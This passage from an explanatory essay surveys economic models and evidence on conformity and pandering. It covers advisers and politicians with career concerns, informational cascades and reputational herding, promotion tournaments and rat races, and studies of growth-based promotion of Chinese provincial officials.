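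This resembles the logic of the no-men in Kim and Ryu, who disobey to look able. Their yes-men conform for a more innocent reason. An instruction carries information of its own, so a subordinate can't sensibly ignore it even when their own evidence points the other way. Prat assumes that agents don't know their own ability. He notes that agents who did could show confidence by making a bold choice, which would weaken the pressure to conform, but his main results would still hold.

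In Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole's *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Oldtimers* (1996), managers want to look like fast learners. Early in their careers they overreact to their own new information, and later they resist changing course because a change would reveal that they had been wrong. Gilat Levy's *Anti-Herding and Strategic Consultation* (2004) showed that decision-makers with career concerns may contradict public opinion too often and even turn down free advice. In an earlier paper by Levy, judges overturn precedent more than is good for society because doing so makes them look able.

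### Advisers who don't want to look biased

Unlike the engineers, who wanted to look competent, an adviser may worry about seeming prejudiced or in someone's pay. Learning the truth afterwards helps much less in this case. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) imagines a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. A policymaker would take that advice seriously, but because racists also oppose affirmative action, giving it makes the social scientist look more likely to be racist.

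In Morris's model, an adviser sees a signal of whether the state is 0 or 1 and sends a message to a decision-maker. A good adviser wants what the decision-maker wants, while a biased one always wants the decision-maker to lean towards 1. Suppose the two types are equally likely and the signal is right 80% of the time. If the decision-maker expects good advisers to report their signal honestly and biased ones always to say 1, then an adviser who says 0 must be good. Saying 1 damages an adviser's reputation even if it turns out to be right, because the probability that the adviser is good falls from 0.50 to 0.44. If it turns out to be wrong, that probability falls to 0.17.

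Even an adviser who is public-spirited and doesn't care about popularity may lie now to be believed about something else later. In the model's second and last period, a message of 1 from an adviser with a reputation of 0.50 raises the decision-maker's belief in state 1 from 50% to 60%. The same message from an adviser with a reputation of 0.90 raises it to 75%.

If later decisions matter enough, first-period advice becomes uninformative. Good advisers avoid saying 1 to protect their reputations, which makes saying it stronger evidence of bias, so biased advisers avoid it too. When every adviser says 0, the message reveals nothing about the state or the adviser, so a stronger concern for reputation makes a good one harder to earn. When later decisions matter less, concern for reputation restrains biased advisers and can help the decision-maker identify them. Morris finds that these benefits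 can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice.

Pavesi and Scotti (2017), in *Good Lies*, show that the complete breakdown depends on the adviser's competence being known. If the decision-maker is unsure about both competence and bias, advisers again benefit from being right, and strong career concerns can make both biased and unbiased advisers tell the truth. But if everyone tells the truth, the decision-maker never learns who is biased. A politician who cares mostly about future decisions and is choosing among experienced analysts may do better if the biased ones sometimes slant their advice, because they will be wrong more often and lose their jobs.

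Chen and Ishida find that advisers can give politically incorrect advice out of concern for their long-term reputation, so an audience can't safely treat such advice as blunt honesty.

### When politicians pander

Elected leaders face much the same problem, with voters as the audience. Snyder (2011) gives the example of Earl Warren in an account of research at Stanford's business school. As governor of California, Warren denounced a plan to make university staff swear loyalty oaths. Seven months later, facing re-election at the height of the McCarthy era, he proposed an oath for every state employee. According to the political economist Kenneth Shotts, Warren's later writings show that he knew the law violated the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably be ineffective.

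Shotts used the case in a 2001 paper with Brandice Canes-Wrone and Michael Herron. In their model, some leaders have better information than others, and voters may or may not learn how a policy worked before they vote. A leader who knows that a popular policy is wrong may pander, but under some conditions has a better chance of re-election by choosing the unpopular policy that serves the public. Sometimes a leader, like the contrarian engineers, has an incentive to choose an option that is both unpopular and bad.

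In later work with Scott Ashworth, Shotts described an "asymmetric burden of proof". Voters re-elect a leader who chooses the popular policy unless they learn it was wrong, but re-elect one who chooses the unpopular policy only if they learn it was right. Suppose a leader is 90% sure that the unpopular policy is better, and voters have a chance q of learning which is better before the election. The leader wins re-election with probability 1 − 0.9q after choosing the popular policy and 0.9q after choosing the unpopular one. A leader who cares only about winning will therefore choose the unpopular policy only if q is above about 56%.

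A good press should raise q, and Ashworth and Shotts find that it usually reduces pandering. But even unbiased journalists make mistakes, and a leader who fears unfair criticism of a sound but unpopular policy may choose the popular one instead. A press that criticizes the leader only when evidence of error is overwhelming can make honest decisions more likely.

### Whether officials should face voters at all

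Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), assume that the official always knows the right action, so voters have only the official's motives to worry about. With probability π the official wants what fully informed voters would want, and otherwise wants the opposite. The popular action is right with probability p. If G is the satisfaction of making one's preferred decision, R the value of holding office and β the weight placed on the future, then staying in office for a second term is worth

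δ = β(G + R)/G

times as much as making the preferred decision now. When δ is above 1 and voters learn nothing about results before the election, officials of both kinds choose the popular action, and the voters can't tell them apart.

Suppose p is 0.7 and π is 0.6. Over two decisions, referendums produce 1.4 right answers on average and an unelected judge produces 1.2. The pandering politician produces 1.3, by copying the voters in the first term and following personal preference in the second. The better of the other two options, referendums or a judge, always does at least as well as a politician who panders like this.

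Officials can pander less if voters are likely enough to learn the truth in time. Let q again be the chance that they do, and let δ be 2, as it is for an official who values office as much as one good decision and doesn't discount the future. Full pandering is possible only if q is at most 25%. If q is above 50%, all officials can be expected to make the right first-term decision, including those who would privately prefer the wrong one. Between those levels, officials who share the voters' aims choose correctly and the others sometimes do, so the first decision is right 76% of the time.

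Maskin and Tirole conclude that unelected officials should make technical decisions whose results take a long time to appear. They add that a panderer has little reason to pay for research into which policy works, but good reason to pay for opinion polls. Independent evaluators can raise q, but those who need public approval to keep their jobs may pander too.

### What presidents and judges did

Canes-Wrone and Shotts tested some of these ideas on 235 presidential budget proposals from 1972 to 1999, comparing them with surveys of what the public wanted to spend. Presidents seeking re-election followed public opinion more closely when the election was near. Newswise's *Presidential Responsiveness in Election Year Politics* quotes their finding that presidents with approval ratings well above or well below average were the most likely to take unpopular positions. This may be because one budget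 decision is unlikely to change the result for a president who is far ahead or far behind.

The pattern fits career concerns, but it doesn't prove pandering. A president who moves towards public opinion may have come to agree with it, and budgets don't show what the president privately thought. The Lyon experiment avoided this problem by recording workers' opinions before they learned the manager's. Warren's earlier speech against oaths provides similar evidence for a single case.

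Evidence on American judges is consistent with this. Maskin and Tirole cite a study by Timothy Besley and Abigail Payne, who found that workers file more employment-discrimination charges in states where judges must win re-election. Among states that appoint their judges, those with life terms have the fewest charges. Besley and Payne attribute the difference to judges' incentives rather than to who becomes a judge, but the number of charges filed is an indirect measure of how judges decide.

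### Recommending whatever the audience will accept

Pandering can also arise with no reputation at stake. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser and a decision-maker who agree about which project is better, but the adviser gets nothing if the decision-maker rejects every project.

Suppose a chief executive wants a board to fund one of two projects. The first is worth either 1 or 7 and the second either 4 or 6, with each value equally likely. Only the chief executive knows the actual values. The board can also fund neither project and keep its money, which is worth 5.2. If the chief executive always recommends the better project, the board accepts the first when it is recommended, because it must be worth 7, but refuses the second, because it is worth only 5 on average.

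So when the projects are worth 1 and 4, the chief executive in equilibrium recommends the first a third of the time, although both sides would prefer the second. This makes a recommendation of the second project more credible, because the chief executive recommends it less often when it is worth only 4. The board accepts the first project whenever the chief executive recommends it, and accepts the second a quarter of the time.

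The chief executive panders towards the first project even though the second is worth more on average, 5 against 4. The direction of pandering depends on how good each project looks once the chief executive has ranked it above the other. Che and colleagues also show that a better alternative to the projects can hurt the decision-maker. If keeping the money were worth less than 5, the board would accept honest advice and get 6 on average, but at 5.2 it gets only 5.75. It would do better to let the chief executive choose, since they always agree on which project is best.

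## Following earlier colleagues instead of one's own evidence

The advisers and officials discussed so far adjust to a superior or an audience, but people also adjust to each other. In an informational cascade, like the one in the hiring committee, people follow the popular choice because they expect it to be right. In reputational herding, they follow it even if they privately think it is a mistake, because being wrong with others damages a reputation less than being wrong alone.

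### How a cascade starts

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people choosing between two unfamiliar restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking there is a 51% chance that A is better. Each person also has a private tip, and the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of them favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first. The second person infers the first person's tip from that choice, decides that it cancels out their own, and goes to A because of the 51%. The second person would have gone to A with either tip, so the third learns nothing from the second's choice and is in the same position, as is everyone after. All 100 end up at A, although their tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

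Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, independently developed a similar model and calculated how often cascades go wrong. Suppose regional managers decide one after another whether to stock a new product, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each runs a private trial that gives the right answer 70% of the time. Managers can see earlier managers' decisions but not their trial results. Each wants only to make the right choice.

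The first manager follows the trial. If the first manager stocks the product, the second does too after a favourable trial. After an unfavourable one, the evidence is evenly balanced and the second manager tosses a coin. The first two choices therefore have these probabilities:

| First two managers | If the product is good | If the product is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Both stock it | 59.5% | 19.5% |
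| They differ | 21% | 21% |
| Both refuse it | 19.5% | 59.5% |

The 59.5% is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.15), where 0.15 is the chance that the second manager has an unfavourable trial and the coin favours stocking. Now suppose both have stocked the product and the third manager's trial is unfavourable. Bayesian updating gives

P(good) = (0.595 × 0.3) / (0.595 × 0.3 + 0.195 × 0.7) ≈ 0.57

The third manager should stock it anyway. The fourth knows that the third would have stocked it whatever the trial showed, so the fourth learns nothing from that decision and does the same calculation, as does every manager after that.

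If the first two managers differ, their evidence cancels out and the third starts afresh. The chance that no cascade has begun is about 4% after four managers and below 1% after six. Every fresh start has the same odds, so the share of cascades that are wrong is

0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595) ≈ 0.25

A manager who relied only on the trial would be wrong 30% of the time, so seeing dozens of earlier decisions hardly helps. If eleven managers voted without seeing each other's choices, the majority would be wrong only about 8% of the time. (That figure assumes independent errors, which AI agents that share one underlying model may not have.)

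Some cascades go wrong because managers flip a coin when the evidence is balanced. If they always trusted their own trials in that situation, only 15.5% of cascades would be wrong. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues point out in their survey of the field, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), that an overconfident second manager would therefore help everyone who came later. Banerjee found that people might agree in advance to stop the first few decision-makers from seeing anyone else's choice.

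### Why a little news can end a cascade

Even after a thousand managers have stocked the product, their choices may reflect the trials of only the first two. Suppose the product then fails a test published in a magazine. The test is right only 60% of the time, less often than any manager's own trial, but a manager with an unfavourable trial now puts the chance that the product is good at 47% instead of 57%, and doesn't stock it. A manager with a favourable trial still does. Because choices again depend on private evidence, later managers can learn from them, and the cascade may reverse.

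Occasional public tests can therefore help a lot. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that when private trials are right 75% of the time, the thousandth manager has an 81% chance of being in a correct cascade. An average of one public test per thousand managers raises that chance to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

They suggest a possible real case from a New Mexico village, where 84 growers began trying a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share growing it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949 because the villagers decided it tasted worse. But the growers had eaten the corn by then, so the reversal may have been due more to good evidence than to a fragile cascade.

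An announcement made before anyone has decided can do harm. If head office publishes a trial that is right 71% of the time, the first manager will defer to it, and so will everyone else, so they will be wrong 29% of the time instead of 25%. A respected colleague who speaks first can have the same effect. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, voted in reverse order of seniority. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe this in their survey as a way to limit the influence of senior judges.

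Conformity is harder to break than in a cascade when people face punishment for standing out, as in threshold models of public opinion, or when they benefit directly from doing what others do. Each new conformer may then give others more reason to conform, whereas the thousandth manager to join a cascade adds no evidence that the product is worth stocking.

### Being wrong together

In Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), managers care about what the labour market thinks of their ability, and may ignore good private evidence to imitate each other. In the lecture slides *Reputational Herding* (2011), Moreno de Barreda says the key assumption is that able managers see parts of the same truth, while weak ones see unrelated noise. An unpredictable event can therefore mislead many able managers at once. A manager who makes the same mistake as a colleague may have been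 able but unlucky, whereas one who errs alone looks more likely to be weak.

In a simplified version, two managers decide in turn whether to make an investment that is equally likely to succeed or fail. Half of all managers are able, but none of them know whether they are. Able managers all see the same evidence, which is right 80% of the time, while weak managers' evidence is no better than a coin toss. If the first manager invests but the second has unfavourable evidence, their evidence cancels out, so the second manager thinks success and failure are equally likely.

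If the market expects honesty and later learns the outcome, it will assign these probabilities to the second manager's being able:

| Second manager's choice | Investment succeeds | Investment fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invests as well | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Refuses | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.33 |

The market initially put the chance that the second manager is able at 0.50, so being wrong along with the first manager does very little damage to the second manager's reputation, while being wrong alone does a great deal. Even being right alone is worse for that reputation than being right together. Two able managers would never have disagreed, so a disagreement proves that at least one of them is weak. The second manager therefore invests despite the unfavourable evidence.

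Now suppose able managers are still right 80% of the time but make their mistakes independently. Once the market knows the outcome, the first manager's choice no longer affects its opinion of the second. A manager's reputation is 0.62 after a right choice and 0.29 after a wrong one. With success and failure equally likely, investing and refusing both give an average reputation of 0.45, so the second manager has no reason to copy the first. Scharfstein and Stein concluded that herding requires able managers' errors to be at least partly correlated.

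Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a reply also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this conclusion depends on a coincidence, which in the example is that success and failure were equally likely at the start. If everyone initially puts the chance of success at 60%, conflicting evidence leaves it there. The second manager then expects a reputation of 0.48 from investing and 0.42 from refusing, and so copies the first even when their errors are independent. Without the colleague's choice, the second manager would have put the chance of success at 45% and refused. The second manager is pandering much as the weak bridge engineers did, except that a colleague has helped to set what the audience expects.

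Correlation matters more when managers have some idea of their own ability, because confident managers gain by standing out. Suppose the odds are even again and the second manager has private reasons to be 60% sure of being able. Ottaviani and Sørensen's formulas imply that this manager will contradict the colleague if errors are independent, but copy the colleague if able managers see the same evidence.

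Reputational herding can also continue after news that would end a cascade. In the example with correlated errors, the second manager gains by copying as long as the investment has more than about a 12% chance of success. Public evidence would have to be about seven times as likely if the investment were bad as if it were good to lower that chance from 50% to 12%. That ratio was only one and a half for the magazine's unfavourable test.

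Hiding the colleague's choice from the market would work better, because the manager could no longer share the blame. Paying managers for good results should also weaken reputational herding, but it would not prevent a cascade, because everyone in a cascade already wants to be right. Banerjee draws this contrast with Scharfstein and Stein, noting that the people in his model keep all the returns from their choices and still herd.

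### What people do in experiments

The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published a laboratory test of cascades in 1997. Hung and Plott replicated it and describe the design in *Information Cascades*. A random draw selects one of two states, and each participant receives a private signal about which state was drawn. Participants announce their guesses in random order, each after hearing all the earlier ones, and earn a reward for being right. Anderson and Holt found that cascades formed and reported that their data supported the theory very well.

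Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested experimentally whether people copy others for the reason the theory gives, which is Bayesian updating. They found little support for it, and the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better.

In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, Weizsäcker (2010) pooled 13 experiments and found that people copy others too little. Participants copied only 44% of the time when copying was the better choice. The average participant went against their own signal only if the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although anything above even odds should have been enough.

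Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, reanalysed largely the same data as Weizsäcker, covering 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. Weizsäcker had estimated how reliable the signals were from the draws that happened to occur, while they used the true figures, which the participants knew. They calculated that participants copied others 60% of the time when that was the better choice, and followed their own signal 92% of the time when that was better. They also estimated that people typically abandoned their own signal once its chance of being wrong reached 61%, down from the earlier estimate of 68%. Even when copying was best, participants earned 87% of what they could have.

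These results suggest that the 70% example is too pessimistic. The third manager had only a 57% chance of being right by copying, which would not persuade a typical participant in either analysis to copy. If real managers are as stubborn as those participants, cascades should start later than in the model, and more of them should be right because managers will have revealed more of their private evidence beforehand.

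### Herding outside the laboratory

*Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* attributes the correlation among stock analysts' earnings forecasts to informational, reputational or naive herding. Correlation alone doesn't show which kind of herding is responsible, and analysts who read the same company accounts would produce similar forecasts without herding.

Cipriani and Guarino (2015), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, estimated how often traders ignored their own information. On days with bad events, an average of 1% of traders were herd buyers, and on days with good events, 2% were herd sellers. Herding still left the price an average of 4% further from the asset's fundamental value than it would otherwise have been. These low rates may not carry over to other settings, because buying raises a share's price and makes copying the buyers less attractive, a deterrent the regional managers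 did not face.

The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues cites evidence from Zhang (2010) that patients waiting for a transplant refuse good kidneys because people ahead of them in the queue had refused them.

### Why copying alone does not escalate

A cascade can leave a whole organization making the same mistake until something new becomes public, and reputational herding can keep the mistake going even then. But neither gives people a reason to go further than the colleagues they are copying. Before seeing their own trials, the third and the thousandth managers in a cascade are equally confident, at about 75%, that the product is good. A manager who copies for the sake of reputation wants to make the same choice as colleagues, and doing something more extreme would set that manager apart.

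Copying can look like escalation for a while if people choose how much to do rather than whether to do it. Suppose each manager orders one unit for every percentage point of confidence that the product is good. After four favourable trials in a row, the orders run 70, 84, 93 and 97. Each manager goes further than the last because evidence accumulates, but no order can exceed 100, and an unfavourable fifth trial would bring the next order back to 93. Later managers can also infer each manager's evidence from the size of the order. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their survey that cascades do not occur when actions respond to private evidence in this way, so later managers can correct early mistakes.

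Each person will keep going further than the last only if going further is itself rewarded, as when a promotion goes to whoever ranks first.

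## Competing for rank: promotion tournaments and excess effort

Economists call a reward scheme a tournament if its prizes, such as promotions, depend on rank rather than on absolute performance. Lazear and Rosen (1981) set out the standard model in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*. Among other things, they hoped to explain why a vice-president's salary might triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills have barely changed. They suggested that the president's salary is a prize that makes people work harder in all the jobs leading up to the presidency.

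Firms may use tournaments because it is often cheaper to rank people than to measure what each of them produces. Lazear and Rosen contrast salesmen, whose output is easy to observe and who typically earn a rate per sale, with executives, who compete for promotion. Rebitzer and Taylor add that a court can't enforce a bonus that depends on a manager's private judgment of performance, but in a tournament everyone in the firm can see whether it awarded the prizes it promised. Tournaments still fail if managers give those prizes to their favourites.

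### How hard two rivals work

In the basic model, two workers each produce an output equal to effort plus luck. The higher output earns the prize W₁ and the lower one earns W₂, however close the result. When two identical workers each choose their best level of effort e, given what the other is doing,

c′(e) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0)

The left side is the marginal cost of effort, meaning the added burden on the worker of a little more effort. On the right, g is the probability density of relative luck, the difference between the two workers' luck. Its value at zero reflects how likely a near tie is, and so how often a little more effort would change the winner.

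If effort e costs the worker e²/2, its marginal cost is e. With a prize gap of 10 and relative luck that is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, g(0) is about 0.2 and each worker's effort is about 2.0. At that level, another 0.1 of effort costs about 0.2. It raises the chance of winning from 50% to 52%, which is also worth 0.2 because the prize gap is 10.

If a unit of effort is worth 1 to the firm, the efficient level of effort is 1. At that level, each worker produces output worth 1 at a personal cost of 0.5, for a net gain of 0.5. At an effort of 2, output is worth 2 but the personal cost is also 2, so the excess half of the effort eliminates the entire net gain.

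A prize gap of about 5 would produce the efficient level of effort. Lazear and Rosen expect competition between employers to push the gap to that size, because a firm that overworks its staff will lose them to one with a smaller gap. Officials in a dictatorship usually can't move to a rival government, so a ruler whose prizes are too large may face no such pressure to reduce them.

### Why the excess stops

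The same example shows how each worker should respond to the other.

| Rival's effort | Worker's best reply |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.4 |

If both workers started at zero effort and kept adjusting to each other, their effort levels would rise from 0 to 1.5, then 1.9, then 2.0, and stay there. Their efforts are strategic complements only while the contest is close. Against a rival at 4, a worker has so little chance of winning that more effort is hardly worthwhile, which is also why weaker rivals may give up. No worker would choose an effort that costs more than the prize gap of 10, so effort would not exceed about 4.5.

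Lazear and Rosen conclude that contests are feasible only when chance is a significant factor. If the standard deviation of relative luck were 1 instead of 2, the formula would give an effort of 4, at a cost of 8, for an even chance of gaining 10, so either worker would do better to give up. But if one gave up, the other could relax, and the first would then have a reason to compete again.

Lazear and Rosen show that a firm can get the same effort without making workers compete, by paying a prize to anyone who beats a fixed standard. How hard people work depends on the size of the prize and on how much a little more effort improves their chance of winning it.

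In another common model, associated with the economist Gordon Tullock, rivals spend money or time to improve their chances, and the spending need not produce anything useful. They might be courting whoever makes the appointment. If one spends x and the other y, the first wins with probability

x / (x + y)

If the prize is worth 10, two rivals each spend 2.5 in equilibrium, or half its value in total. Five rivals spend 8 in total and ten spend 9, although each of the ten spends only 0.9. More is also wasted when small differences in spending matter more. If the chance of winning depends on the squares of x and y, two rivals spend 5 each and use up the whole prize. They won't spend more than that on average, because they would do better to stay out. In this model, as in Lazear and Rosen's, the size of the prize limits the waste.

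### Overwork as proof of keenness

Competition can also produce overwork when people use long hours to show what kind of worker they are. Rebitzer and Taylor trace this idea to a 1976 paper in which the economist George Akerlof described a "rat race" on a production line whose workers share the rewards of their total output. The employer can't tell who is inclined to work hard, so hard workers subsidize the others. The firm can solve this by running the line faster than even the hard workers like, because the others will dislike the speed more and leave.

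Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, applied the idea to large American law firms. Because partners in these firms share the profits, they have a strong interest in promoting people who won't slack afterwards. They can't observe keenness directly, so they look at the hours that associates (junior lawyers) have billed to clients.

Suppose that joining a partnership of keen lawyers is worth 10 to anyone, and that each extra weekly hour as an associate reduces that value by 1 for a keen lawyer and by 2 for a reluctant one. The reluctant lawyers will stay away only if the firm demands at least 5 extra hours. The keen lawyers therefore lose half the value of the partnership, even if they get nothing useful done in those hours. The firm has no reason to demand more than 5, because 5 is enough to keep the reluctant lawyers away.

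All the firms might be better off if they cut hours together. But a firm that cut hours alone would attract every lawyer in the market who is reluctant to work long hours, so overwork can persist even if such lawyers are rare.

Landers and colleagues surveyed associates at two large firms on the East Coast. Most said they would prefer to work fewer hours for correspondingly lower pay, but their willingness to cut back depended on how long other associates worked. The partners treated long hours as a sign of motivation when deciding whom to promote.

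Later surveys also found that many associates would accept such a trade. In an unscientific survey of 2,377 respondents, reported in ABA Journal's *Associates in the Trenches*, 84.2% of associates said they would take less pay for a lower billable-hour requirement. In a survey of younger associates cited by Bloomberg Law's *Partners, Associates Have Totally Different Views on Long Hours*, more than half said they would give up some salary for fewer hours. These answers fit a rat race, but people who simply dislike their hours would say the same. The dependence on colleagues' hours is better evidence of a rat race, though it comes from only two firms.

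Hours may also matter beyond the firm. Rebitzer and Taylor cite research by Dora Gicheva on people who had registered for a business-school admissions test. Working longer hours when young was associated with faster wage growth later, but only among those who worked at least 48 hours a week.

Barlevy and Neal (2015), in *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets*, offer a different explanation for long hours. They note that every associate becomes a partner in the law-firm model of Landers and colleagues, whereas many real firms dismiss those they don't promote. In Barlevy and Neal's model, nobody knows at first which associates are talented, and a heavier workload reveals more about them. Long hours therefore help firms find good partners, and if this explanation is right, some of the effort that looks wasted may be worthwhile.

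### Gambling and sabotage

In the models so far, workers can win only by working harder. In Hvide (2002), *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, they can also choose how risky their work is, and they take too much risk and put in too little effort.

The first example shows how a gamble can replace effort. If one worker takes on a project that raises the standard deviation of relative luck from 2 to 8, and both know it, extra effort will rarely decide the winner, so both cut their effort from 2 to about 0.5. Each still wins half the time, but the disutility of that effort falls from 2 to about 0.1. The gamble is even more attractive to a worker who has fallen behind. It raises the chance of winning from 2% to 31% for someone who trails by 4 units.

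Hvide found that a firm can restore effort and discourage gambling by giving the top prize to the worker with the "most moderate" output. An earlier version of the paper describes ranking people by how close they come to a benchmark. This could help explain why fund managers sometimes earn more for a mediocre performance than for an excellent one. But if the benchmark comes from the superior's opinion, the firm will again be paying workers to agree.

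Rewarding rank also encourages sabotage, because lowering a rival's output by one unit improves a worker's chance of winning as much as raising their own by one. If sabotage costs the same as effort in the example, each worker will put in 2 units of each. Each then cancels the other's effort, so their average output is zero, and each bears a total cost of 4. A worker paid a fixed rate for output would have no such reason to harm a colleague. Narrowing the prize gap reduces sabotage, but it also reduces effort.

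### Winning promotion by agreeing

A supervisor often has to decide whom to promote before anyone knows how the employees' decisions turned out. Nyman and Cummins studied such contests among employees who gather private evidence and use it to make an investment decision, and found that the employees agree with the boss too much.

A simplified example shows why the excess depends on the supervisor having a strong prior and little information arriving later. Two employees run different branches of a business, and each must decide whether to expand or close their branch. The supervisor initially thinks each branch has an 80% chance of being worth expanding. Each employee's evidence is right 85% of the time. The promotion goes to whoever seems more likely to have decided correctly, and a coin toss breaks ties.

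An employee whose evidence favours closing the branch should think closing is 59% likely to be right. But a supervisor who expects honest decisions and hasn't yet seen any results will think a decision to expand is 96% likely to be right. An employee who closes will therefore lose to any rival who expands and can only tie with one who also closes, so expanding raises the chance of promotion by 50 percentage points. If the results arrive before the promotion, closing gives the better chance, but by only about 9 points. The employee will follow the evidence only if the results are at least 85% likely to arrive in time.

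| Supervisor's prior for expanding | Accuracy of the employee's evidence | Chance that closing is right, given evidence for it | Chance of timely results needed for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85% | 59% | 85% |
| 60% | 85% | 79% | 63% |
| 80% | 95% | 83% | 61% |

Nyman and Cummins suggest several remedies, including a larger pay rise on promotion. This is surprising because Prendergast found that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay altogether. In the example, a larger prize raises the value of agreeing and the value of being right in the same proportion, so it can't directly change which one an employee chooses. But it gives employees a reason to do more research, which can make their evidence strong enough to be worth following. If their accuracy rises from 85% to 95%, as in the last row of the table, honesty is the better choice even when timely results are much less likely.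 If results can't arrive before the promotion, even a huge prize won't help.

Another remedy is to make employees' information more closely correlated, for example by holding tournaments among people who do similar tasks. This may work much like a larger prize. Two managers in the same city suffer the same downturn, so their shared luck cancels out when the supervisor compares them. In Lazear and Rosen's model, if half the variance in each worker's luck is shared, the standard deviation of relative luck in the example falls from 2 to 1.4 and effort rises from 2.0 to 2.8. But shared evidence also led Scharfstein and Stein's managers to copy each other, so the remedy could backfire if employees see their colleagues' decisions first.

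A firm can also reduce the influence of any one supervisor's prior by having a committee evaluate employees. If the other members bring the average prior down from 80% to 60%, honesty requires a 63% chance of timely results instead of 85%. The committee has no effect if all its members share the supervisor's opinion.

Finally, the firm can abandon the tournament and give each employee an individual contract. This works best where the firm can pay for an objective result. If the supervisor's opinion is still the only measure, employees no longer compete with each other, but they still have the incentive Prendergast describes to report what they think the supervisor believes.

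Some competitions encourage people to stand out instead. Dvorak, Fischbacher and Schmelz (2020), in *Incentives for Conformity and Anticonformity*, show in theory that the prospect of punishment encourages people to conform, while the prospect of reward encourages them to differ. A firm that dismisses its lowest-ranked employee may therefore get more conformity than one that promotes its highest-ranked.

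How far rivals go also depends on what the superior ranks them on. Advisers who compete to come closest to a minister's harvest forecast have no reason to exceed it. They do have a reason if the minister instead promotes whoever delivers the larger harvest, much as some governments promote officials for economic growth. The rivals will then stop when the added chance of promotion no longer justifies the effort of producing another tonne, and by that point the harvest may be well above what the minister wanted.

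## Promotion contests among Chinese local officials

China since its market reforms began in 1978 is the best-studied case of a government that may promote officials for achieving economic growth. Each level of government, not voters, appoints, promotes and dismisses the leaders of the level below. The central government therefore controls the careers of the leaders of 31 provinces, and each province controls those of the leaders of its prefectures (the cities and surrounding areas it governs), which contain counties. Many economists think these officials compete in a tournament like Lazear and Rosen's, but some researchers doubt that they do.

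### Why comparing provinces can reveal effort

A governor whose province grows slowly can blame bad luck, but Xu (2011) points out that this excuse is unconvincing if similar provinces are prospering. Economists call it yardstick competition when a principal judges each agent against others who face similar conditions.

The comparison is useful only if the agents share most of their luck. In a model that Xu built with Maskin and Qian, what matters is how uncertain one official's luck remains once the principal knows another's. If each official's luck has variance 4 and the correlation between them is ρ, the remaining variance is

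4 × (1 − ρ²)

Suppose luck has a variance of 4 in every province and ministry. If luck in two provinces has a correlation of 0.8, comparing them leaves a variance of about 1.4. If the correlation between a ministry of agriculture and a ministry of manufacturing is 0.3, comparing them leaves about 3.6, so a minister can blame bad luck more convincingly than a governor can. The Soviet Union ran its economy through such ministries, while Chinese provinces resemble one another because each contains many industries. Maskin, Qian and Xu tested this with data on Chinese state-owned firms from 1986 to 1991. Regions were the better yardstick in 70% of their comparisons, and industries in none.

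### Whether growth wins promotion

Li and Zhou (2005), in *Political turnover and economic performance*, studied 254 provincial leaders who served between 1979 and 1995. Leaders whose provinces grew one standard deviation faster than average were about a third more likely than usual to be promoted, and those whose provinces grew one standard deviation slower were 30% more likely to lose their posts. If the usual chance of promotion were 7%, the faster growth would raise it to just over 9%. Most leaders of fast-growing provinces stayed in the same post.

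*Relative performance evaluation and the turnover of provincial leaders in China* (Chen, Li and Zhou, 2005) extended the data to 344 leaders and to 2002. Growth under a leader's predecessor counted against the leader about as much as the leader's own growth counted in favour. This makes it less likely that the central government was just sending its favourites to provinces that would have grown quickly anyway, because those favourites would have been compared with predecessors who had fast growth too. Xu still conceded that no study had clearly ruled out this explanation.

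Other researchers found that connections mattered more. Shih, Adolph and Liu's study of who rose within the party's Central Committee, *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (2012), suggests that ties to top leaders determine promotion. Ran Tao, Fubing Su and colleagues (2010) challenged the tournament theory more directly. According to *Officials Promotion Tournament in China Theory and Evidence* (2015), they argued that local growth figures were inflated and that the centre sometimes posted officials to a province to give them experience. They also re-estimated the link between growth and promotion for 1980–1995 and 1979–2002, almost the same periods as in the original studies, and found no tournament.

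*Political Selection in China* (Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim, 2014) offers a way to reconcile these results. It counts a provincial leader as connected if the leader and a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group that decides on provincial promotions, had worked in the same branch of the party or government at the same time. Between 1993 and 2009, growth one standard deviation higher raised a connected leader's chance of promotion by 5.3 percentage points more than an unconnected leader's, a large difference given that the average promotion rate was 7%. Leaders with weak growth rarely won promotion, whether or not they had connections.

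Studies that ignore this interaction could easily produce different estimates. Suppose good growth adds 1 point to an unconnected leader's chance and 6.3 points to a connected one's. The average effect would be about 2 points in a sample where a fifth of leaders have connections, but almost 4 where half do.

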